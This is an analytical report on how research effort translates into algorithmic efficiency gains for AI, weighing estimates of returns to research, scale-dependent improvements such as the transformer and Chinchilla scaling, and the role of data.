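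Epoch AI also points out that these figures are hard to compare with the threshold of 1, which applies to the cost of *running* AI researchers. The vision data measure the compute needed for training, and the reinforcement learning data measure how much experience a system needs to learn a task. An improvement in either could help AI researchers more or less than an equal reduction in running costs.

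### Why steady trends can't show that effort matters

Models that use a measure of effort often fit the record no better than a model that sets λ to zero, because effort and efficiency rise together. In the Jones equation, the logarithm of A's growth rate is a constant plus λ · ln R − β · ln A. Suppose A triples and effort doubles every year. The growth rate of A is then constant, so changes in the last two terms must cancel. They cancel if λ is 1 and β is 0.63, or if λ is 0.5 and β is 0.32. They also cancel if both are zero, in which case efficiency would have tripled every year whatever researchers did. The first two pairs share an r of 1.58, so steady trends can identify this ratio, but only if we assume that effort matters.

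Real data are not perfectly smooth, so they contain a little more information than smooth data would. If ln A and ln R have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of observations for separating λ from β is multiplied by 1 − ρ². In the data on American productivity and research that Bloom and colleagues collected, the correlation is 0.974, so 67 years of data provide about three effective observations.

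Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the US economy corresponds to an r of about 0.32 if λ is 1. Erdil and colleagues fitted their noisy equation to the same data and got about 0.25, with a standard error of 0.06 among fits in which λ was positive, so the two methods agree well on the ratio. But their estimate of λ was 1.33 with a standard error of 0.82, and the p-value for a test against zero was 0.13. They conclude that the data alone give little support to the idea that more researchers drove productivity growth, so believing it requires other reasons.

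The result is a reason to doubt the precision of the estimates, but not to conclude that research has no effect on technology, which would be strange. Stockfish passes the test (p = 0.004) because the amount of testing rose and fell in ways that did not closely track efficiency. Even there, when Erdil and colleagues fitted both versions of the model to the first 80% of the data, the version with effort made the remaining 20% only about 16 times as likely as the version without effort did.

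### From computer vision to a best guess

Later estimates rely heavily on the figure for computer vision. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), r is the number of times software doubles when *cumulative* research effort doubles. If effort grows exponentially, cumulative effort grows at the same rate, so this definition agrees with the steady-state ratio. Forethought defends this definition by analogy with experience curves, in which each doubling of cumulative production cuts a product's cost by about the same percentage, as has happened for decades with solar panels and transistors. Forethought acknowledges that this support is indirect, because the curves track production and not research.

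Forethought also roughly estimates r for algorithms of all kinds. The median type of algorithm improved by 28% a year on large problems, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year, which gives an r of about 4. In an unpublished preliminary analysis, the estimated r was at least as high for language models as for vision.

Forethought then raises its estimate to a best guess of 1 to 4, to allow for improvements after pretraining and for new capabilities. Similar calculations give about 7 for computing hardware and about 5 for graphics chips since 2006, which makes this estimate less surprising. But the past software gains came while researchers had more and more compute for experiments, so Forethought lowers the range to about 0.5 to 2 if hardware stops growing.

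Davidson and Houlden make the adjustments one at a time in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* Their version of r includes only the contribution of research labour. It equals this report's r multiplied by 1 − γ, the weight of labour.

| Step | Labour-only r |
|---|---|
| Computer vision estimate | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI researchers more capable | 2.8 |
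| Improvements after pretraining add to the gains | 4 |
| Experiment compute stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer look for ideas that work only on larger hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns fall as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

The final range is 0.4 to 3.6, which is simply the median divided and multiplied by three.

The first adjustment is mostly a change of units. Davidson and Houlden measure a software improvement by the number of extra copies of an AI researcher that would be equally useful, and they estimate that doubling training efficiency is worth doubling the number of copies twice. As with squaring A, this doubles r without making any idea easier to find. This is the right unit for estimating how much research AI systems could do, but the resulting r is hard to compare with Stockfish's 0.83.

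The fourth row is harder to defend. The model gives labour and compute equal weights in a Cobb-Douglas function. If both had grown at the same rate in the past, half of the progress would have come from compute, and the estimate should fall from 4 to 2. If compute had grown twice as fast as labour, it should fall to 1.3. Scaling the remaining steps in proportion would give a final median of about 0.8 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, instead of 1.2.

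Davidson and Houlden justify the smaller cut by arguing that the most useful experiments are close to the size of the largest models, and that labs can't run more of these than before because the models have grown too. They add that work after pretraining depends less on experiments. If so, compute growth contributed little to past progress. This argument is reasonable, but it fits the near-frontier form of the equation, and their model uses the raw-compute form. Whether their median is above or below 1 depends on this choice.

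Cunningham and colleagues estimate r at about 1 from threefold yearly growth in both efficiency and research inputs, without using the vision data. Their measure of research effort includes compute, so the estimate isn't directly comparable with 1.2 either. If labour accounts for about 30% of research spending, as at some of today's labs, an r of 1 corresponds to a labour-only value of about 0.3, just below Davidson and Houlden's range.

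### What the input data leave out

In a young field, a narrow count of researchers can grow much faster than the body of work the field draws on. The vision estimate is based on the number of people who wrote papers on both computer vision and deep learning, which the published figures imply grew about 1.9-fold a year. This growth was fast partly because so few people worked on deep learning in 2012. If the relevant pool of researchers had grown 1.5-fold a year, the ratio of growth rates would be 2.3 instead of 1.45.

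Language models present the same difficulty. Counting only papers on language leaves out ideas from other fields. For example, researchers developed residual connections, which pass information around a layer of a network, for image recognition. A count of lab staff excludes the academic research that labs use. Counting all of computer science would include too much, since most of it has no bearing on language models.

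Omitting outside researchers makes r too low if their number has grown more slowly than the labs' own staff. Omitting growing experiment compute makes r too high, because gains from compute are then counted as gains from researchers. The table gives r for the previous section's example, in which A triples, labour doubles and experiment compute quadruples every year. It assumes that the wider community whose work matters grows 1.5-fold a year, and that labour and compute have equal weights.

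| | Counting lab staff | Counting the wider community |
|---|---|---|
| Compute left out | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| Compute included | 1.1 | 1.2 |

An analyst who makes both mistakes gets 1.6 instead of the correct 1.2. The errors partly cancel here, but they may not in other cases. The correction for outside research could be small if few academic ideas work at the scale of frontier models.

Omitting compute is the more serious error when predicting the effect of extra labour alone. With compute fixed, only labour's half of the 1.2 counts, which leaves 0.6. The naive calculation gives 1.6 for the same quantity, which suggests that progress would accelerate, while the correct figure suggests that it would slow down.

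Another problem with headcounts is that new recruits may be less productive than the people already in the field, a point Erdil and colleagues make about research spending. If so, effort has grown more slowly than headcount, and r is higher than estimates based on headcount.

### What the output data leave out

Analysts cannot observe efficiency directly, so they either choose a benchmark and track how much compute a fixed score requires, or fit a statistical model that averages over many systems. Erdil and colleagues find neither method fully satisfactory, because software progress varies with the task and the size of the computation. For example, the compute needed to pass a narrow benchmark can fall sharply while the compute needed to pass a broad one hardly changes.

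An average growth rate also does not show the timing of progress, which is needed to separate λ from β. The average could be the same whether efficiency tripled every year for a decade or grew slowly and then surged when reasoning models arrived. A steady-state calculation would be wrong in the second case.

Better data would still leave the problem of extrapolation. The Jones equation was designed for economies in which productivity and the number of researchers grow by a few percent a year. It puts no limit on how much work can happen in parallel, so it implies that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes. In reality, some experiments must finish before others can start. An estimate of r based on gradual growth may therefore be of little use for predicting the effects of a sudden thousandfold increase in research labour. For that case, studying which research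 tasks AI systems still can't do, and why, might be more informative than refining the estimate of r.

### Could research effort rise without ideas running out?

All these estimates assume that rising effort offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In the rival "second-wave" growth models, which Trammell discusses in *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, a growing population spreads its research over more and more products, so total effort rises without ideas getting harder to find.

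Bloom and colleagues' evidence from single technologies did not settle whether ideas are getting harder to find across the economy. Trammell describes a reply by Aghion and colleagues (2025), who argue that entrepreneurs may abandon a product once it becomes hard to improve and replace it with a new one that has more room for improvement. Each product would then show diminishing returns without the economy as a whole running out of ideas.

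Something similar could be true of AI. Researchers have moved from architectures to pretraining data to reinforcement learning for reasoning, and total effort has grown along with the number of topics. If a lab doubles both its staff and the number of topics it works on, effort per topic is unchanged, and a calculation based on total staff overstates the effort needed to sustain progress on each one. But a new topic only counts towards A if it improves the same models as the old ones. New products in an economy are valuable simply because people like variety, but variety has no clear equivalent benefit for a lab trying to reduce the compute needed for a given performance.

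Trammell noticed a problem with second-wave models. If constant effort improves each product at a constant rate, concentrating researchers on fewer products makes those products improve faster. Most of these models also assume that a large enough quantity of the remaining products can make up for lost variety. Taken literally, they imply that an economy could produce unlimited output almost immediately by rapidly cutting the number of products it makes. Any country, or even a single firm, could have tried a modest version of this, so it's hard to believe that such large gains were available all along.

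The exception is a 1998 model by Alwyn Young, in which extra researchers on the same product add very little. In reply to a comment, Trammell explains that the exponent on existing ideas is 1 in this model, while progress rises only with the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of researchers. In the Jones equation, this means φ is 1 and λ is close to zero, so crowding is severe but ideas do not get harder to find. This resembles the case that the American productivity data could not rule out, where growth continues at its own pace almost regardless of research effort.

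Stockfish is evidence against that combination, at least for one program. Its λ is about five standard errors above zero, and its β about seven. Trammell also thinks that the growing difficulty of progress explains most, but not all, of the long decline in research productivity. Red tape and changes in research culture may also contribute. They would lower θ over time, which could easily be mistaken for a positive β.

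### What can we say about φ itself?

If research effort affects progress at all, steady progress despite rising effort is strong evidence that φ is below 1. If φ were 1 and λ were 0.4, about the value for Stockfish, doubling research effort every year would raise the growth rate of A by 32% a year, or 16-fold in a decade. Long records of software progress show no acceleration close to this. Cunningham and colleagues likewise interpret past estimates as showing that acceleration would not sustain itself without further feedback loops, such as AI systems doing research.

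The sign of φ depends on λ as well as r. The table applies the formula from the start of this section to a range of estimates.

| r | φ if λ = 0.4 | φ if λ = 0.6 | φ if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (US economy) | −0.6 | −1.4 | −3.0 |
| 0.83 (Stockfish) | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| 1 (language models) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 1.4 (computer vision) | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 3.5 (SAT solvers) | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

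φ is negative only when r is smaller than λ. For software, this requires both a low estimate of r and very little crowding. Crowding is probably substantial: λ was 0.39 for Stockfish, Davidson and Houlden assume 0.6, and a review of studies from other fields, cited by Erdil and colleagues, found fairly strong diminishing returns to research inputs.

When A is measured by training efficiency, φ for machine learning is therefore most likely between 0 and 1. If so, ideas are getting harder to find only in the weaker sense that a team of fixed size makes smaller percentage gains each year. The only direct estimate supporting this range is for a chess program. Estimating φ for language models would require a long record of a lab's efficiency and effort, including periods when effort changed abruptly, and no lab has published such a record.

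## Do efficiency gains hold at every scale of training compute?

The estimates of r and φ so far treat algorithmic efficiency, A, as a single number, which implies that tripling A triples what a lab gets out of its chips at any scale of training. This is probably wrong for language models, because a few of the most important improvements have helped far more in large training runs than in small ones.

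### What a single multiplier assumes

The usual unit of algorithmic progress is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a change cuts the compute needed for the same performance. Building A out of such gains requires assuming that each one is scale-invariant, meaning that a gain of 3 at one amount of training compute is a gain of 3 at every other. Multiplying A by training compute to get effective compute makes sense only under this assumption. On a graph of performance against the logarithm of compute, a scale-invariant improvement shifts the whole curve sideways, while a scale-dependent one also changes its slope, so the horizontal distance between the old and new curves varies along the curve.

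The compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance can fall at very different rates depending on the level. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) estimates that, for image classifiers, this compute halved every 7.7 months at 60% accuracy, every 6.7 months at 80%, and every 0.7 months at 88%.

Some of this variation may be noise, which is a serious problem when there are only a few models to compare. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with a fifth of the training compute. If that rate held for a year, efficiency would grow 5^12-fold, or more than 200 million-fold. Separating noise from scale-dependence requires old models trained with widely differing amounts of compute. These are scarce, so *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which also compares language models, could not test for scale-dependence.

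### The estimate of threefold a year

The widely used figure of threefold yearly progress comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. Instead of choosing one level of performance, they fitted a formula to about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023. It starts from a scaling law, which relates a model's loss to its number of parameters, N, and the amount of text it trained on, D:

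loss = a/N^x + b/D^y

Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Ho and colleagues multiplied N and D by factors that grow exponentially with the publication date, so that a 2023 model behaves like an older one with more parameters and data. They estimated the pace of progress by finding the growth rates that best fit the models' losses.

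In their preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval: 4.5 to 14.3 months), a 2.7-fold efficiency gain per year. Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, their estimates imply a gain of about 22,000-fold.

Ho and colleagues checked whether progress came through the exponents x and y, which would make it scale-dependent. When they forced all progress to come through the exponents, the formula predicted left-out models about as badly as one with no algorithmic progress at all. When they allowed both kinds of progress, changes in the exponents added little, and they concluded that this effect was negligible.

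This is weaker evidence than it looks, because training compute grew over the same period. Suppose that labs adopt one new method in 2018, that its advantage over the old method doubles with every tenfold increase in compute, and that training compute grows tenfold every two years. The measured advantage then doubles every two years, even with no new ideas after 2018. A formula in which progress depends on the date will fit this history well. Ho and colleagues acknowledged that the effects of time and compute were hard to separate, and warned that recent innovations might do little for small models. They also noted that none of their data directly showed a gain of even 10,000-fold.

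### Labs choose the size of their training runs

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, also objects that the formula assumes all labs have equally good algorithms at any given date. If the labs with the best algorithms also collect the most data, the formula attributes some of the algorithms' effect to the data and underestimates progress. If labs with good algorithms use less data because they need less, it overestimates progress. In a simulation where true progress was 45% a year, the estimate was 16.5% when the correlation between algorithm quality and data was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5.

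The estimate may be too high. In experiments that hold algorithms fixed, loss falls with data at an exponent (y in the formula above) of about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues estimated 0.04. The estimated rate of progress in data efficiency has this exponent in its denominator, so Whitfill calculates, as a first pass, that the estimate overstates progress by a factor of nine.

That factor applies to the growth rate, not to the total. Threefold progress a year would become 1.13-fold, and 22,000-fold over nine years would become about threefold. This is hard to believe, because the transformer alone probably contributed more than a threefold gain. Whitfill stresses that the exponents could differ for many other reasons, and Ho and colleagues suggest that theirs is low because of the range of model sizes in their data. Even so, Ho called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal"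 in Epoch AI's newsletter. In the same newsletter, the original estimate, recalculated with newer data, has a 95% interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

Whitfill's preferred remedy is to run experiments, in which the researcher sets the compute and the algorithm independently.

### Removing improvements one at a time

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues ran experiments of this kind in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). (The figures below are from the current, revised version.) They started with a modern transformer of only 3.6 million parameters and replaced its components one by one with older alternatives, a procedure called ablation. For each replacement, they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

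Most of the gains were small. A newer activation function (the simple formula applied inside each layer) gave a 1.17-fold gain, and a newer way of encoding word positions gave a 1.44-fold gain. Normalising a layer's inputs instead of its outputs gave a 1.87-fold gain, and a better optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training) gave a 1.67-fold gain. Changes to the learning-rate schedule made less than 5% difference.

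Multiplying the separate gains exaggerates their combined effect. The product was 21.7-fold, including the gain from replacing the LSTM, the leading type of language model before the transformer. When Gundlach and colleagues compared a modern transformer with an LSTM directly, they measured a gain of only 7.9-fold. They attribute the difference to components being suited to each other. For example, a Model T engine might perform worse in a modern car than in a Model T, which would make the modern engine look more important than it was.

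The size of this effect depends on the method. The separate gains from changes made since 2017 multiply to 3.55-fold. The measured total was 1.33-fold when Gundlach and colleagues compared fitted curves, but 2.7-fold when they compared individual training runs.

They then added estimates from other studies for three things they couldn't easily test: better data, better tokenisers (which split text into units) and mixture-of-experts models, in which only a few specialised sub-networks process each piece of text. These raised the total at small scale to 76-fold, still 290 times smaller than 22,000.

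Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, had already proposed that some advances help only with a lot of compute. They tested several changes on a small GPT-2-style model at two sizes. In the table, a gain below 1 means the change made training less efficient.

| Change | Expected to depend on compute? | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
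|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | yes | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | yes | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalisation | no | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | no | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both of these plus FlashAttention | no | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The first two rows are versions of the step in which a transformer relates words to each other that use fewer computing resources. They behaved roughly as Sanderson and colleagues predicted, hurting the small model and having almost no effect on the larger one, though neither helped. The effects in the other rows also change with scale. The combined gain fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size.

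These results can't establish a trend, because they cover only two sizes and training stopped after 50,000 steps, while a full run takes about 600,000. They show that a gain measured at one small scale may not hold even at a slightly larger one. They give no evidence that the components interfere strongly with each other, since the combined gains are within about 7% of the products of the separate gains.

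### A gap that widens with compute

To see how gains change with scale, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes and fitted a curve to each family. They subtracted an estimated floor, the part of the loss that no model can remove, and found that the rest falls as a power of training compute:

| Model | Exponent |
|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 |
| Transformer with 2017-style components | 0.089 |
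| Modern transformer | 0.093 |

Small differences between exponents matter a great deal. Suppose the old method's loss above the floor is a · T^(−p) and the new method's is b · T^(−q). The gain f is the number of times more compute the old method needs to match a new model trained with compute T:

a · (f · T)^(−p) = b · T^(−q)

Solving for f gives

f = (a/b)^(1/p) · T^(q/p − 1)

If p and q are equal, the gain does not depend on training compute T. For the LSTM and the modern transformer, q/p − 1 is about 0.39, so each tenfold rise in compute multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 2.4. Gundlach and colleagues measured a 7.9-fold advantage at a fairly high loss and a 29-fold advantage at a lower one. Their curves imply an advantage of about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels.

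Other estimates of the transformer's advantage are lower. Sanderson and colleagues calculated a 20- to 50-fold advantage from results in the original transformer paper. Ho and colleagues used a statistical method and estimated 7.2-fold, with an interval from 3.3 to 46.

The two transformers have almost the same exponent, so Gundlach and colleagues treat the components added since 2017 as scale-invariant. This is a reasonable approximation over the range they tested. But by the formula above, even the gap between 0.089 and 0.093 would nearly double the gain over six orders of magnitude.

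Their second scale-dependent improvement is a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most additional compute into model size. With ten times the compute, a developer following this rule would use 5.4 times as many parameters and 1.9 times as much data. In 2022, the DeepMind team behind the Chinchilla model found that the two should grow about equally, by 3.2 times each for the same increase in compute.

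The two rules produce similar models at around 10^19 operations and diverge above that. Gundlach and colleagues' formula gives a gain from switching of about 1.9-fold at 10^21 operations, 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10^22 and 18-fold at 10^24.

The largest of these figures probably overstates what developers gained in practice. Under the formula, a developer following the old rule with the compute used for PaLM, a large Google model from 2022, would build a model with about 2.3 trillion parameters, but PaLM had 540 billion. Using a different calculation, Ho and colleagues estimated only a fourfold gain at PaLM's scale.

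### From 7.9-fold to 3,360-fold

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these results to 1.3 × 10^22 operations. This is the 2023 value on a trend line for notable models, but that year's largest training runs used much more compute. Because the gains multiply, the shares in the table are shares of the logarithm of the total gain.

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the log gain |
|---|---|---|
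| LSTM to transformer, using Kaplan's rule | 352-fold | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Scale-invariant changes, including mixture of experts | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | 3,360-fold | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total efficiency gain. At 10^16 operations, by contrast, the total gain could be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement Moore's Law would bring over ten years.

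Gundlach and colleagues compare their total with the 22,000-fold figure and find a 6.5-fold gap, which better data, tokenisers or many small innovations might explain. This comparison understates the gap, because they treat both totals as covering 2012 to 2023, but Ho and colleagues' total starts in 2014. If compute requirements had halved every eight months for all eleven years, that total would be about 93,000-fold and the gap about 28-fold.

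### The same models, two rates of progress

A scale-dependent gain also makes the *rate* of progress depend on the baseline. Imagine a lab that trains the same kind of model every year, a transformer with a mixture of experts, and changes nothing except the amount of compute, which grows 4.1-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues calculate its progress against two older designs:

- Against LSTMs, its efficiency gain grows by about 63% a year.
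- Against dense transformers, which use the whole network for every piece of text, the gain is always twofold. It grows by 0% a year.

Both calculations are correct. The lab's models pull further ahead of what an LSTM could achieve with the same compute, even though the lab has found no new ideas. An analyst who uses the LSTM baseline and counts every increase in A as a discovery would repeatedly credit the lab's researchers with discoveries they didn't make.

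This complicates the idea production equation. Cunningham and colleagues accept in an appendix that capability can't simply be A × T, and they say that Gundlach and colleagues show this "conclusively". That word seems fair for the claim that gains vary with scale, but too strong if it also covers the size of the gains in frontier models.

Efficiency gains appear slower when training compute is held fixed. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) gives a rough estimate based on an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' figures. At a constant 10^18 operations, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 13 months, compared with about every 7 months along the historical path of rising compute. Nearly all the progress at constant compute came from one change, the switch to transformers.

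*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a critique on the forum LessWrong, goes further and argues that the eight-month halving time is mostly an artefact of Ho and colleagues' method. It estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, excluding the transformer, have raised efficiency less than tenfold, or about 30% a year. Its author claims no expertise in training language models, and several of the numbers are guesses.

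### How far can small experiments reach?

The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters. The main result is about training runs that use roughly 100,000 times as much compute, an extrapolation that Epoch AI calls heroic. The scaling exponents might change over that range.

The total of 3,360-fold is very sensitive to the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents. If the true difference is 25% smaller or larger than measured, and the curves still match the experiments at 10^16 operations, the total could be anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. In each case, the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain, so the claim that scale matters is considerably more secure than the estimate of the total.

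The comparison may also overstate the transformer's advantage over the LSTM. Researchers needed years to learn how to scale transformers well, and nobody has put similar effort into large LSTMs, so better settings could narrow the gap. The comparison could also understate the advantage, because Gundlach and colleagues trained on passages of only 128 tokens (words or parts of words), and transformers may have a larger advantage on long texts.

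Earlier evidence on exponents is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite studies in which different architectures or optimisers had almost the same exponent, and a speech study in which transformers scaled better than LSTMs.

Their constant twofold gain for mixture-of-experts models is doubtful. Forethought cites two later studies in which the gain over dense models grows with compute. One finds a 7-fold gain at 10^22 operations and the other a 20-fold gain at 10^20, so their estimates differ widely. If either is right that the gain grows with compute, scale-dependent changes account for more than 88% of the overall efficiency gain, and a lab that only scaled up its models would appear to make progress even when measured against the dense transformer.

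The reconstruction also stops in 2023, before reasoning models, and omits the methods that let models handle long texts. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* calls it suspicious that Gundlach and colleagues can explain so much of the 22,000-fold gain without these methods, and infers that some of their estimates must be too high.

### How much of the progress is in the data?

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same web text dataset, because losses on different datasets aren't comparable. Their experiments therefore can't measure efficiency gains from better data, which other researchers think are the largest.

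Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for everything that compute doesn't explain. The main example is Qwen3, an open model from 2025 with almost the same architecture and training setup as Llama 2 from 2023. Qwen3 performs far better, which Millidge attributes to a larger dataset with many more examples of the skills that benchmarks test. Millidge also notes that two companies that supply labs with data have revenues of around $1 billion each. Millidge admits to relying mostly on experience and proposes testing the claim directly by training old and new architectures on old and new data to see whether architecture or data makes the difference.

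In the test of this kind described earlier, Patel and Han found a 12.0-fold gain from data and a 3.7-fold gain from methods, which multiply to 44-fold. But when they directly compared the 2019 method and data with those of 2025, efficiency had grown by only 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold in six years. As in Gundlach and colleagues' ablations, the combined gain was much smaller than the product of the separate gains.

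Patel and Han's finding that the gains came mostly from data is compatible with Gundlach and colleagues' finding that they came mostly from two scale-dependent changes, because Patel and Han's design excludes both changes. Their earliest method is GPT-2, which is already a transformer, and they chose the best division between model size and data for every combination. Both studies do measure the improvement in transformer components, and it is modest in each, at 3.7-fold for Patel and Han and between 1.3- and 2.7-fold for Gundlach and colleagues. So the evidence fits a history in which the transformer brought one very large gain that grew with compute, and better data brought much of the gain after that.

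A comparison with GPT-2 supports a similar conclusion, though less reliably. Nanochat, a small open-source project, matches GPT-2's score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, while the original training run cost about $43,000. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that this 600-fold fall could combine a 6-fold gain from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from tuning the code to the hardware, and 8-fold from better data. The split is a guess, but it shows that the cost of training can fall this much without a comparable improvement in algorithms.

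The importance of data also depends on how performance is measured. Patel and Han scored their models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. A carefully filtered dataset can help a lot on such questions while doing little to improve a model's predictions of ordinary web text. Their largest data gain came from a dataset filtered by a classifier trained to identify text that improves model performance.

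Gains from better data may also depend on scale, but in the opposite direction, shrinking as models grow. Patel and Han point out that a small model has little capacity, so it benefits from a careful choice of text, while a large one can absorb almost any useful text. Heavy filtering also leaves less text, which a large model would have to read many times. Forethought cites a paper which claims that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. Many architecture changes are meant to keep very large training runs stable, a benefit that doesn't show up in small experiments.

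Both effects suggest that data accounts for a smaller share of progress at the frontier than in Patel and Han's small experiments. But their datasets are mostly different selections from the same web crawl, and include none of the expert-written or AI-generated text that labs now pay for. That text could raise data's share at the frontier.

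## What does scale-dependence do to the idea production equation?

When an existing idea is worth more in larger training runs, algorithmic efficiency (A) rises with training compute as well as with new ideas. The Jones equation, however, attributes the whole rise to research.

### Growth in A without new ideas

Suppose a new architecture's advantage over the old one grows as T^δ, where δ (delta, unrelated to the constant in Romer's rule) is the percentage rise in the advantage from 1% more training compute. Let B be the efficiency that comes from ideas that help equally at every scale. Then

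A = B · T^δ

and the growth rates are related by

g_A = g_B + δ · g_T

The last term requires no research. Gundlach and colleagues calculated that a lab whose only change is 4.1-fold yearly growth in compute would see a 63% yearly gain over LSTMs, which implies that δ is ln 1.63 / ln 4.1, or about 0.35. Their fitted scaling exponents imply 0.39, and the difference is about the size of the rounding and fitting error in those exponents.

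The value of δ varies between improvements. It is zero for a scale-invariant improvement. For the switch from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's, Gundlach and colleagues' formula gives a δ that approaches 0.5 in very large runs, so the advantage would double every year at the same growth in compute.

This also distorts the timing of progress. From 2017 to 2023, growth at 63% a year would multiply the transformer's advantage by 19. Researchers had found the idea by 2017, but in a year-by-year record of A, the later 19-fold gain counts as the output of research done from 2018 to 2023.

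### The error in r

With scale-dependent gains, dividing g_A by g_R to find the returns to research, r, gives

measured r = g_B/g_R + δ · g_T/g_R

The first term is the true return and the second is the error. This assumes that the difficulty of finding new ideas depends on the ideas already found, not on what they are worth at today's scale. The table shows the size of the error when A triples and training compute grows 4.1-fold each year, with δ = 0.35.

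| What counts as effort | Yearly growth in effort | Measured r | Corrected r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour only | 2.0-fold | 1.58 | 0.88 |
| Labour and compute, growing equally fast | 3.0-fold | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Experiment compute only | 4.1-fold | 0.78 | 0.43 |

The correction is rough because it combines two numbers from different comparisons. The threefold figure is an average over many kinds of language model, while the δ of 0.35 is specific to transformers and LSTMs. If the baseline were a recent transformer, δ might be close to zero, but A would also have grown more slowly.

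The error has little effect on a forecast in which training compute keeps growing as before. If training compute stops growing, the term δ · g_T immediately becomes zero, and growth in A falls from 3-fold to 1.84-fold a year even if research effort keeps rising at the same pace. But a slowdown in research effort takes months or years to have its full effect.

Scale-dependence affects proposals to limit the size of training runs. Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would cap runs at 10^24 operations. The agreement would also restrict research on algorithms, partly because its drafters expected the compute needed for a given capability to fall threefold every year, or 243-fold over five years. If it fell 1.84-fold a year instead, the five-year fall would be only 21-fold, so the cap would stay effective for longer and the case for restricting research would be weaker.

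Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strongly capability responds to better algorithms from how strongly it responds to training compute, and acknowledge that the two can differ if progress favours large scales. They differ here because effective compute is A × T = B · T^(1.35), so a 1% rise in training compute raises it by 1.35%, while a 1% rise in B raises it by only 1%.

### What if training compute stops growing?

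In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues contrast two models of capability, C. The usual one is C = A · T. The other, which they present as an extreme case, is

C = min(A, T) · T

where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. Better algorithms help in this model only if the lab has enough training compute to use them. The table holds T at 100 while A rises, and then raises T in the last row.

| A | T | C = A · T | C = min(A, T) · T |
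|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

The models agree until A reaches 100, so we can't tell them apart using data from a period when A was below T. After that, a hundredfold improvement in algorithms adds nothing in the second model, and capability stays at T², or 10,000. But when training compute later rises tenfold, capability rises 100-fold, because the lab can then use some of the algorithms it had already developed.

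An analyst who assumed the first model and calculated A as C/T would misread this history. Measured A would stay at 100 through the freeze and jump to 1,000 when the new chips arrived. Researchers would seem to have run out of ideas and then suddenly recovered, when they had been finding ideas all along that the lab couldn't yet use.

When training compute is the limit, measured A rises in proportion to T, so δ is 1. Gundlach and colleagues' results imply a smaller δ, and they found several improvements that help at every scale. Their evidence therefore fits A = B · T^δ better, where a freeze in training compute slows progress without stopping it. But most of the gain they reconstructed came from scale-dependent changes, and nobody knows how many scale-invariant improvements are left.

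### Did labs find large-scale ideas because they were scaling up?

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that labs favoured large-scale algorithms because they expected to keep scaling, which allows a more optimistic reading of the same history. Economists use the term "directed technical change" for cases where incentives steer inventors towards one kind of technology over another.

For example, suppose a lab has time to develop only one of two methods. One gives a threefold gain at any scale. The other gives a twofold gain today, but its gain grows with training compute T as T^0.35. If training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the second method overtakes the first after about ten months, and after three years its gain is almost ninefold. The lab should choose the first method if it expects its compute to stay fixed, but usually the second if it expects to keep scaling. Someone who studied only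 the choices of labs that expected to keep scaling might therefore conclude that scale-invariant ideas were rare.

Cunningham and colleagues support this with a thought experiment. We could have lived in a world where researchers already knew which architectures would lead to superintelligence and lacked only the compute to run them. We may not live in that world partly because nobody had an incentive to look for algorithms that needed far more compute than they had. If so, a lab with fixed compute might redirect its search and still make rapid progress.

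However, incentives don't guarantee that there are small-scale ideas to find. Academic groups have worked with little compute for years, and efficiency has improved far more slowly at small scales than at large ones. This suggests that small-scale ideas are scarce, but the evidence is not very strong, because the groups with the least compute also had a small share of the field's money and researchers.

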